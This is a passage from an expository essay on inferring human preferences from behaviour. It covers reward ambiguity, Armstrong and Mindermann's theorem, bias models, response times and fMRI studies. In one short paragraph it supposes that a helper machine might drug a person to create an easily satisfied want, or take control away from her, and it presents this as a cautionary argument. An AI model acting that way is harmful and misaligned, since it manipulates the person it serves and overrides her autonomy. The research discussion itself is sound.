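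The result also depends on which hypotheses the machine considers. Suppose it adds the hypothesis that Nadia is indifferent, which would make each trip a coin toss and give these four trips a probability of 0.0625. With equal starting probabilities and *β* = 1, health is still the most probable, at 0.58 against 0.34 for indifference. With *β* = 3, indifference becomes the most probable at 0.60, and health falls to 0.40. Someone who reliably does what she prefers would drive only about one day in twenty if she preferred walking, so a single drive in four trips counts heavily against that preference. Under Boltzmann choice, the reward of zero everywhere predicts random behaviour, so a long run of walks would soon rule it out.

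Economists use the same formula with a different explanation. In their field of dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions, a person always takes the best action, but some of what affects her is invisible to the observer. Perhaps Nadia drove on Tuesday because she had a heavy bag. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden influences follow a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, with 1/*β* as the spread of the hidden influences. A helper who thinks the drive was a lapse might hide the car keys, while one who thinks of the heavy bag would leave them where they are. (Telling such cases apart is a separate problem, which remains even if the formula fits perfectly.)

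### What a correct human model leaves open

Even if the machine has the right human model, knows *β*, and can watch Nadia indefinitely, it still can't narrow the possible reward functions down to one.

The simplest ambiguity is an added constant. If every step of an endless series earns 5 extra points, the total for every course of action rises by the same amount, so no choice changes. But if one of the actions ends the series early, the extra points favour carrying on.

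Choices may also fail to reveal the scale of a person's rewards. If she always takes the best action, doubling every reward changes nothing she does. With Boltzmann choice, doubling the rewards makes her more consistent, so observers can recover the scale if they know *β*, but not otherwise.

The largest ambiguity comes from what Ng and colleagues called potential-based shaping in 1999. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, with zero for any state where the process ends. When an action *a* takes someone from state *s* to state *s*′, change the reward to

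*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

She gains a state's potential when she arrives and loses it when she leaves, and after discounting the two cancel. The total for a whole history therefore changes only by the potential of its starting state. This change is the same for every option she has there, so her choices stay the same. In an endless process, giving every state the same potential adds a constant to the reward at each step.

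For example, suppose Nadia can walk home from the hospital by a footpath that leads through a park, or by the main road, where she passes a coffee kiosk. To keep the numbers simple, *γ* is 0.5. Here are two reward functions for her walk:

| | Park-lover | Path-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the footpath | 0 | 2 |
| Then crossing the park | 4 | 0 |
| Taking the main road | 1 | 1 |
| Then continuing along it | 0 | 0 |
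| Total by footpath | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 |
| Total by main road | 1 | 1 |

Shaping the park-lover's rewards with a potential of 4 for the park and 0 for everywhere else gives the path-lover's rewards. With *β* = 1, both types take the footpath on 73% of evenings. As long as nothing about the route changes, the machine can't find out which type Nadia is by watching her, however long it watches.

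Cao and colleagues describe all the reward functions that fit a person's observed behaviour under a close relative of Boltzmann choice, in which she also gains something from varying her behaviour. For any set of numbers *v*(*s*), one for each state, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour and makes *v*(*s*) the value of being in state *s*. They explain this by counting. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. But the probabilities of the three actions in a state add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only two independent facts per state, or 20 in all, which leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

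Setting them all to zero gives an answer that looks absurd but fits perfectly. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often she takes it (divided by *β* if that isn't 1). Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. If Nadia takes the footpath 73% of the time, the footpath gets −0.31, the main road gets −1.31, and the park gets nothing, as if she never looked beyond the next step.

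Choices are also ambiguous when their results depend on chance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that an observer can move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the choices it predicts, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose it rains on half of Nadia's walks in the park. She might enjoy wet and dry walks equally, at 4 points each, or she might get 8 points from a dry walk and none from a wet one. Both average 4, so if she has to choose her route before she knows the weather, her choices don't show which is true.

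### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

A change in Nadia's surroundings can help the machine distinguish between reward functions that previously predicted the same choices. If roadworks divert the footpath so that it joins the main road beyond the kiosk, a park-lover gets nothing from the footpath and 1 point from the main road. With *β* = 1, she takes the main road on 73% of evenings. A path-lover still gets 2 points for taking the footpath, wherever it leads, and uses it as often as before. The machine could therefore tell the two apart after a few weeks of roadworks, even if years of ordinary evenings had not been enough.

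Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an observer sees behaviour that comes from the same reward function in two environments where the actions have sufficiently different results, at most one reward function fits, apart from an added constant. Observing behaviour under two different discount factors can also identify the reward function in this way. Suppose Nadia is in a hurry on some evenings, so a reward one step later counts only a quarter as much. If she is a park-lover, the footpath is then worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as the main road, so she takes each half the time. If she is a path-lover, her choices again stay the same.

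The observer has to know the discount factors for this to work. If the machine uses 0.25 for Nadia's usual *γ* when it is really 0.5, it can still explain her ordinary evenings by giving the park 8 points rather than 4. It will then overestimate how much she would give up to be in the park right away. Rawat and Rust mention more recent work showing that observations of people with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors. But the observer has to assume that different people want the same things or, when comparing Nadia on two evenings, that being in a hurry changes only her discount factor.

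The two situations must also differ enough, because, as Cao and colleagues warn, small errors in the observed frequencies can grow into large errors in the rewards when the environments are nearly alike. If the roadworks diverted the footpath on one evening in a hundred, the difference between a park-lover and a path-lover would still exist in principle, but it would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in Nadia's choices.

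Economists often can't change the environment, so they add an assumption instead. A common one is that the reward for one action is known in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which readers could always stop. Setting the reward for stopping at zero was enough to separate readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope for the next one. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will also be wrong, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

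Comparisons are another source of evidence. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who repeatedly compares short stretches of behaviour and says which is better, making Boltzmann errors. With unlimited comparisons and a known *β*, an observer could recover the whole reward function, except the rewards for steps that can never happen. This is partly because a stretch can be as short as a single step, so the person can in effect compare one step with nothing at all.

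Her errors help the observer work out how much better one stretch is than another. If she always picked the better one, the observer would learn only their order. But if she picks the better one 73% of the time when *β* is 1, the gap between them must be 1, and if she picks it 95% of the time, the gap must be about 3. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the exact pattern of errors, which few real people are likely to match.

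All of this also assumes that the observer knows what the person believes, which was the difficulty with Tony's choice of pizzeria. Most methods assume that people know the true probabilities of their actions' outcomes. Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. One study that Rawat and Rust cite assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games, and used their choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances.

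### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

For many purposes, it doesn't matter that several reward functions fit the evidence. Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, a machine that only plans Nadia's usual walk home will choose the footpath whether it infers that she loves the park or the path. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are good enough for choosing the best course of action in the environment where the observer collected it.

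One exception is a record of error-free comparisons. It contains only the order of a person's preferences, which isn't enough for choosing between actions with uncertain results.

Using the rewards in a new environment is much riskier. When the roadworks begin, a machine that has settled on the path-lover's rewards will send a park-lover down a footpath that no longer reaches the park. Even with shaping, the machine would have given the right advice if it had tied the 2 points to arriving in the park and recorded zero for a footpath that leads anywhere else. But Nadia had never taken a diverted footpath, so the machine couldn't have learned from her choices what to record for one.

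Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever actions have new results. If rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward function that perfectly explains someone's behaviour in the old environment can assign any average reward to the actions whose results have changed. The machine's advice about those actions would then depend on which of these reward functions its learning method happens to choose.

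Some experiments have gone better than this worst case. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A robot trained by a method that ties what it learns to the original conditions failed completely. Another learned a reward function with a separate term to absorb the effects of shaping, and used it to develop a new crawling gait. The second method's guarantee assumes that every action has one certain result and that rewards depend only on the state. Economists have also estimated a model from families in the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would respond. Some predictions about new conditions hold for every reward function that fits the observed behavior, so an observer can rely on them without choosing among the functions.

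Not knowing the scale of someone's rewards can be harmless or not in the same way. Suppose Nadia drives to work on 73% of wet days and her neighbour Omar on 95%. If both have a *β* of 1, the difference in reward between driving and walking is three times as large for Omar, but it is equally possible that they care the same amount and he is three times as consistent. A machine that plans each of their journeys separately doesn't need to know which is true, but a machine that had to give one of them the only free parking space at a hospital where they both worked would need to know.

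## Telling preferences from mistakes

An observer with the right human model could at least narrow down whether Omar cares more than Nadia about staying dry or is just more consistent. But somebody has to supply that model. A machine that tries to learn both the model and the preferences from behaviour must decide, for everything a person does, how much reflects what she wants and how much reflects her mistakes.

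### Splitting a person in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function contains what she wants. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her skills, biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy *π*, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

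*p*(*R*) = *π*

To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows her policy and surroundings perfectly. Watching her more can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does. It only has to find the right *p* and *R*.

The trouble is that every reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. Nadia could want perfect lungs or forty cigarettes a day, and with this planner she would behave exactly as she does now. Here are four ways to split her, with what a helper who believed each one might do:

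| What she wants | How she acts on it | What a helper might do |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole, to stay off cigarettes | Fairly well, but she sometimes gives in to a craving | Keep cigarettes out of her reach |
| Whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly | Leave everything as it is |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible | Prevent everything she now does |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that serve no goal | Anything at all |

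Only the top row looks sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate. But all four predict the same behaviour.

The sensible split also has a mirror image. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function the way *p* would treat its negative. Then:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

Nadia smokes if smoking scores 1, refusing scores 0 and she picks the higher score. She also smokes if we reverse both the sign of the scores and her rule for choosing, so that smoking scores −1, refusing still scores 0 and she picks the lower score. The top row of the table, reversed in the same way, describes a woman who wants to smoke as much as she can and nearly always fails.

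A poker game is a more natural example. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other. Most of us would try to find out which motive she has by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but that works only if we assume she would then act sensibly on what she wants.

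A tie like this is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two theories that make identical predictions, so no data can change the odds between them, and anyone who wants a prediction can use either. But a helper has to act on the reward function it chooses. If that function is the reverse of what Nadia wants, the helper harms her more as it gets better at maximizing it.

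Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a machine could do if it assumes nothing about the planner. A machine's regret is how much more reward the best possible course of action would have brought. Whatever such a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right split

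When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Suppose the shortest program for Nadia's policy has 1,000,000 characters, and an instruction such as "apply this planner to this reward" takes 50. Adding that instruction to any split that fits her behaviour gives a program for her policy, so every such split must have at least 999,950 characters. A program can build each degenerate split from her policy with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does". If this also takes 50 characters, the degenerate splits need at most 1,000,050, so they are at most 100 characters longer than the shortest possible split.

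The sensible split might be much longer, because it has to include a judgement about which of Nadia's actions are mistakes and how large each one is, which her policy alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann point to the experiments in which an irrelevant number changed what people would pay. Correcting for this effect would require a full account of it, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine and how strong it is for each person.

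The claim that the sensible split is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible split. If the conjecture is wrong and the sensible split is as short as the degenerate ones, we still can't use simplicity to choose between them. The reversed split is also always about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

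Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate splits remain simple even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, although for some of them this requires planners that have access to the reward function's program. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, and limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude a reward of zero. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate splits, but probably not mixtures of them.

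One gap in the theorem is that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible split is a single character, so the theorem applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations have short programs. But a language designed to make the sensible split short would already have that split built in.

The theorem doesn't show that people have no preferences, or that nobody can discover them. It shows that behaviour and a general taste for simplicity are not enough. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are decisions about what counts as preference and what as error that no behaviour could confirm. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let the data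 do the rest. (Armstrong later proposed looking for some of them inside people's mental models.)

Manipulation shows why the choice of assumptions matters. Suppose a machine gives Nadia a drug that makes her spend her days pressing a button. Her behaviour would fit both the theory that she now wants to press it and the theory that her wants are unchanged but the drug overrides them. A machine that gave the first theory even a small probability might gain by drugging her, because the ease of satisfying the new want could outweigh the low probability that she has it. A machine that treated the second theory as certain would not be completely safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

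### Better prediction is not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this problem remains wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy world.

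Christiano argues that more accurate models of people don't solve the problem of telling preferences from mistakes. A perfect model of an expert lets a machine do what she would do, but no better. To do better, it also needs a model of her errors, so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the mistakes to discard. Christiano calls this model of errors "the main affair." But models are usually tested on how well they predict, and a model can predict well without separating the good part of a decision from the bad part.

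Christiano also doubts that studying the brain would give a neat answer to what a person wants. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hoped to learn. He expects that describing all the ways people fail to pursue their goals rationally would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

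He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. The success of Google Maps' route recommendations fits this view, since drivers and designers broadly agree about what counts as a wrong turn. Designing a city or running a company is different because the consequences affect every part of life, and designers and the people affected may not agree about which ways of living are mistakes.

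### Writing the mistakes into the model

One way to tell preferences from mistakes is to describe particular mistakes in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

Their own model allows for false beliefs, like Tony's about the pizzerias, and for hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, and a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. Three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, she values the doughnut at 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal at 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop,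 she values the doughnut at 6 and the meal, two steps further on, at only 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in and has the doughnut. A fixed discount factor *γ* can't produce this reversal, because it changes both values in the same proportion as she walks.

In one of their examples, Alice doesn't foresee that a doughnut shop will tempt her. She takes the shortest path to the café, which passes the shop, and ends up there instead. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have little reason to take that detour.

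The model computes how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and random error are, given the observed trips. In one test, a person visited doughnut shops on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to random error.

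Evans and colleagues compared these results with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% (±7 points) thought she preferred the café, which is close to the model's figure but also to an even split. In another experiment, people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. People without this background more often suggested that the walker had a false belief or liked one doughnut shop more than the other.

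The model can separate temptation from preference because its designers decided that the value of a meal before discounting is what the person really wants. Someone else could explain the same trips by saying that the person's wants change as she walks, and that she really does want the doughnut more when she reaches the door. Evans and colleagues took their standard from people's judgements, though they thought the field should develop alternatives.

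A person's mistakes can help an observer learn what she wants, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes she makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with a reward on each side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, which reveals her preference. But an observer who thought the optimist was rational would misjudge how much she minded falling in.

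### Learning the mistakes from data

People have many biases, and some are probably still unknown, so a list written in advance will be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. A machine that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

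Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem meant that they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. In one version, they also assumed that the machine was told what she wanted in some of those situations. In another, they instead assumed that her planning was close to perfect, so they trained the machine's model of it on error-free behaviour before fitting it to hers.

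The tests of these methods used simulated walkers in small grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of walker. One made no mistakes, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounting. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann errors, making 12 in all. The machine inferred the rewards from a walker's behaviour, then planned its own route. Its score is the reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum.

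| How the machine modelled the walker | Average score, all walkers | Score, error-free walker | Correct predictions, error-free walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed no mistakes | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned the planner, starting close to perfect | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
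| Learned the planner, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Used an exact planner that assumed no mistakes | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But every method except the last used a neural network that could plan only approximately. For the error-free walker, this lowered performance by more than 10 points compared with an exact planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

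The two bottom rows support Christiano's point about prediction. The method with no starting point predicted the walker's moves best and inferred almost worthless rewards, as one would expect if nothing in the data distinguishes wanting something from wanting its opposite. The exact planner predicted worst and inferred the best rewards. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard for any method to predict the right one.)

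The type of mistake mattered. When the walker made Boltzmann errors, a machine that assumed no mistakes earned 8.5%, while one that assumed Boltzmann errors earned 90.7%. But with most of the biased walkers that made no random errors, assuming no mistakes worked about as well as it did with the error-free walker. Shah and colleagues suggest that these walkers usually reached the best square eventually, and the machine needed little more than that square's location. The experiment included no real people, whose preferences are rarely so easy to summarise.

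### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. When Nadia starts listening to jazz, she may pick many records she doesn't enjoy before she finds out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer from watching someone at this stage. The learner sees the reward from each action, but the machine sees only the actions.

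If a person is a "no-regret" learner, her average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. A machine can then learn what is best for her by assuming that the best action is whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a machine following this rule loses at most 1 point more in total than she lost through her own mistakes. With several states, the machine remembers her last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most 1 point per state.

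However, no method is guaranteed to learn anything else about her preferences. Suppose she always plays jazz. That is a best choice both if jazz is worth 1 to her and everything else 0, and if all music is worth the same to her. Her choices don't distinguish these cases, so the machine's estimate of her rewards may never improve. It could safely put on jazz, but if the jazz station went off the air, it couldn't determine whether folk would do instead.

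The machine does better when the learner keeps making Boltzmann errors but her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. It counts how often she takes each action and chooses the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose jazz is worth 1 point more to Nadia than folk, and *β* is 1. She chooses each equally often for her first 100 songs, then chooses jazz 73% of the time. The machine would estimate the gap at 0 after 100 songs, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The estimate approaches 1 because her later choices gradually outweigh the early ones.

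Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way if she tries every action often enough. They conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error. In settings with several steps, the method recovers the total reward she expects after each action, not the reward for each step, so it still couldn't distinguish a park-lover from a path-lover. It also works only for mistakes that fade or follow the Boltzmann formula. As they point out, even a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly what every action is worth, which real people don't.

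### What a slightly wrong model costs

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that when a person's behaviour departs even very mildly from the assumed model, the inferred rewards can be very wrong. A wrong discount factor can cause this. In Nadia's case, the machine doubled its estimate of the park's value because its model overstated her impatience.

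In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they agree that someone could construct tiny biases that lead to errors of any size. For example, if Nadia takes the main road on 1 evening in 1,000, a machine using *β* = 1 would infer that the footpath is worth 6.9 points more to her. If she took the main road on 1 evening in 100,000, it would infer 11.5. Her behaviour differs by about one evening in 1,000 between the two cases, but the inferred gap grows by two thirds, and it has no upper limit as she takes the main road less often.

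But Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, a single reward function has to fit the behaviour best, and the fit has to get steadily worse further away from it. A more accurate human model would then reliably lead to better inferences. They tested this with simulated and human data.

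These findings are compatible, because a worst case can be terrible even if typical cases are mild. How reassuring the typical cases are depends on whether human biases more closely resemble the random inaccuracies or the constructed ones. A bias that mainly affects choices where a person's values conflict could be small on average and still do a lot of damage, because those are the choices for which a helper most needs to know their preferences.

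### Keeping only what choices never contradict

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that needs no model of mistakes. An option *x* counts as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the circumstances. If her choice between two foods depends on something like their position on a counter, the criterion ranks neither as better for her.

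In Nadia's canteen, the criterion doesn't rank cake against fruit, but it ranks both above an empty plate if she always takes one of them. It would also limit the damage from anchoring. Suppose a shopper would pay up to £16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to £55 after a high one. By this criterion, the shopper is better off buying it at £10 and worse off at £60, but the criterion can't determine which is the case between £16 and £55.

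The criterion also never produces loops. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript chose the safe bet over the long shot, but his prices imply that he would take the long shot over 500 points and 500 points over the safe bet. If he were offered all three, any choice would contradict one of these comparisons. If he took the long shot, the criterion would drop his preference for the safe bet over the long shot and keep the other two comparisons. It still wouldn't rank the long shot above the safe bet, because he chose the safe bet when those were the only options.

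The criterion no longer ranks every pair of options. The more a person's choices vary with circumstances, the fewer pairs it can rank, and an observer who has seen only some of her choices can't be sure that those rankings would hold in the rest. Since Nadia sometimes refuses a cigarette and sometimes takes one, the criterion can't determine whether smoking is better for her. It also treats a mistake as a preference if the person makes it every time. If Nadia smoked at every opportunity, the criterion would rank smoking as better for her, even if she regretted it every time.

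Bernheim and Rangel let an observer exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This would deal with Tony's choice of pizzeria. But somebody has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding, and whether a craving can cause one. This is another normative assumption, though a much smaller one than a complete theory of human error.

### What people assume about each other

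Still, people work out what others want every day. Nadia's colleague might be wrong about the cigarettes, but he would never think she is trying to ruin her life and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people succeed, and often agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone.

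Some of the assumptions we use to tell people's preferences from their mistakes are probably close to the ones Shah and colleagues had to give their machine. We assume that people mostly do things that make sense given their goals, which rules out the reversed split. We expect someone who is careless with one deadline to be careless with the next. We also think we know what people want in some situations. For example, someone who snatches her hand from a hot stove wants the pain to stop. From many cases like this, we can learn how quickly she reacts and how well she judges danger, and use that to interpret what she does when her goals are less obvious.

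Human observers can also compare other people with themselves. The colleague can ask himself what he would want at the end of a night shift and adjust for what he knows about her. For him, the sensible explanation may well be the simplest, as it would be in a programming language with human psychology built in. That could explain why the degenerate splits seem silly to us. A machine starts without this advantage but could learn some of it from what people write and say about each other.

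If designers give a machine these assumptions, they must decide what to do where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The 50 judges in Evans and colleagues' study watched someone go to lunch three times and split almost evenly over what she wanted.

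Nadia's mother and colleague would probably agree that she didn't take the cigarette to damage her lungs, although she knew it would. Her mother might call it a lapse, while the colleague might think that she wanted his company and considered it worth smoking for. A machine could learn to predict both judgements perfectly, and its designers would still have to decide which one it should use, or whether to ask Nadia.

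## Evidence from response times, brain activity, surroundings and words

Nadia's mother and colleague disagree about why she took the cigarette, but a machine might have evidence beyond her choice. It could measure how long she hesitated, scan her brain while she looked at a picture of a cigarette, observe what is lying around in her kitchen, or read what she has written to friends. Each kind of evidence needs its own assumption to connect it to what she wants, and some of these assumptions are weaker than those needed to learn from her choices alone.

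### How long a choice takes

People take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Psychologists have found the same pattern when they ask people which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they like better. This looks odd to an economist, because people spend the most time on decisions where the least is at stake. A common explanation is that the mind gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favours one strongly enough, which takes longer when their values are close.

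In *Time Will Tell*, the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this regularity to learn preferences from noisy choices. They assume that each option has a fixed utility for a person, that random noise with an average of zero shifts how much she values it from moment to moment, and that she chooses whichever option she values more at the time. Boltzmann choice is the special case in which the noise follows one particular distribution. An observer who assumes nothing about the distribution can learn nothing about her preferences from how often she chooses each option, because she could choose one most of the time and still value the other more on average.

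Suppose Nadia buys soup for lunch on 60 days out of 100 and a sandwich on the other 40. Her choice takes 3 seconds when one option is ahead by 1 point and 1 second when it is ahead by 3. Here are two invented explanations for her lunches:

| | Soup narrowly ahead | Soup far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Soup's lead on the 60 soup days | 1 | 3 |
| Sandwich's lead on the 40 sandwich days | 3 | 1 |
| Soup's average lead over all 100 days | −0.6 | 1.4 |
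| Choices made within 1 second | 0 soup, 40 sandwich | 60 soup, 0 sandwich |
| Choices made within 3 seconds | 60 soup, 40 sandwich | 60 soup, 40 sandwich |

The totals are the same in both columns, but she values the sandwich more in the first and the soup more in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that soup has at least as high an average utility as the sandwich if, for every length of time, she has chosen soup within that time at least as often as the sandwich. The second column passes this test, but the first fails at 1 second, so the observer draws no conclusion from it.

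The proof works because a quick choice means a large lead. If soup passes the test, large leads for soup are at least as common as equally large leads for the sandwich, whatever their size, so the average can't favour the sandwich. The observer needs to know only that larger leads produce faster choices, not how many seconds correspond to how many points.

An option that passes this test must have won at least half the choices overall, so the test can never overturn a majority, but it can stop an observer from trusting a misleading one. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20, and her attitude to risk varies. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble's utility is slightly higher on average. The gamble's utility is sometimes higher by as much as 2.31, while the certain payment's is never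 higher by more than 0.83. Her fastest choices would therefore all be for the gamble, and the certain payment would fail the test.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal which of two options a person prefers when nobody has offered her both together. Suppose Nadia chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 75% of the time. For each pair, the observer finds the time that separates the fastest (1 − *p*)/*p* of her tea choices from the rest, where *p* is the proportion of the time she chooses tea. This fraction is a quarter when the alternative is coffee and a third when it is cocoa. If the cutoff time is 1.2 seconds for coffee and 0.9 seconds for cocoa, tea has a larger average lead over cocoa than over coffee, so she prefers coffee to cocoa. From the frequencies alone, the observer might have concluded the opposite.

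This fraction works because symmetric noise puts coffee ahead of tea exactly as often as it puts tea ahead by more than twice its average lead. The fastest (1 − *p*)/*p* of her tea choices are the ones with these large leads, so the cutoff time for them depends only on tea's average lead and not on how noisy her choices are. If the noise also has the same form for every pair, the observer can even predict how often she would choose coffee over cocoa.

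Response times can therefore help separate how much Nadia cares from how consistent she is, which choice frequencies alone can't do. Comparing her with Omar would still require assuming that they decide equally fast when they care equally.

The test also recovers every preference correctly from data generated by the standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology, but real people may not fit those models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the relationship between speed and preference. This is a serious problem in Nadia's case, because if a craving makes her reach for a cigarette immediately, her speed would count as evidence that she strongly prefers smoking.

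### Scans from people who are not choosing

Bernheim and Rangel, whose criterion keeps only preferences that choices never contradict, have also studied how to predict people's choices from data collected when they aren't choosing. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of neural activity. They assumed that the brain's response to a desirable object is related to the object's value, even when there is no decision to make.

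The experiment produced usable data from 27 participants, who had eaten nothing for four hours. They lay in the scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of something at the end, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack in only one pair, and carried out one of the choices.

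For each participant, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 48 of the pairs and used it to predict the other two. The model had not been fitted to the snacks in those two pairs, so it could not succeed just by recognising which snack was on the screen, without learning anything about how much the person wanted it.

The predictions were significantly better than guessing for just over half of the participants, and were right 68.2% of the time for this group. When the predicted chance that someone would choose a snack rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8. The success rate for the remaining participants was below 60%, so the expected accuracy for a new participant would be lower than 68.2%. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012), an earlier fMRI study, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy.

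These figures are hard to judge without knowing how consistently people choose. Suppose someone takes pretzels over biscuits on 80% of occasions. Her choices on two separate days would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The best possible predictor, which always predicts pretzels, would be right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 68% would therefore match her own consistency but fall well short of what is possible. Each participant in Smith and colleagues' experiment chose only once from each pair, so the results don't show how close the method came to the best possible accuracy.

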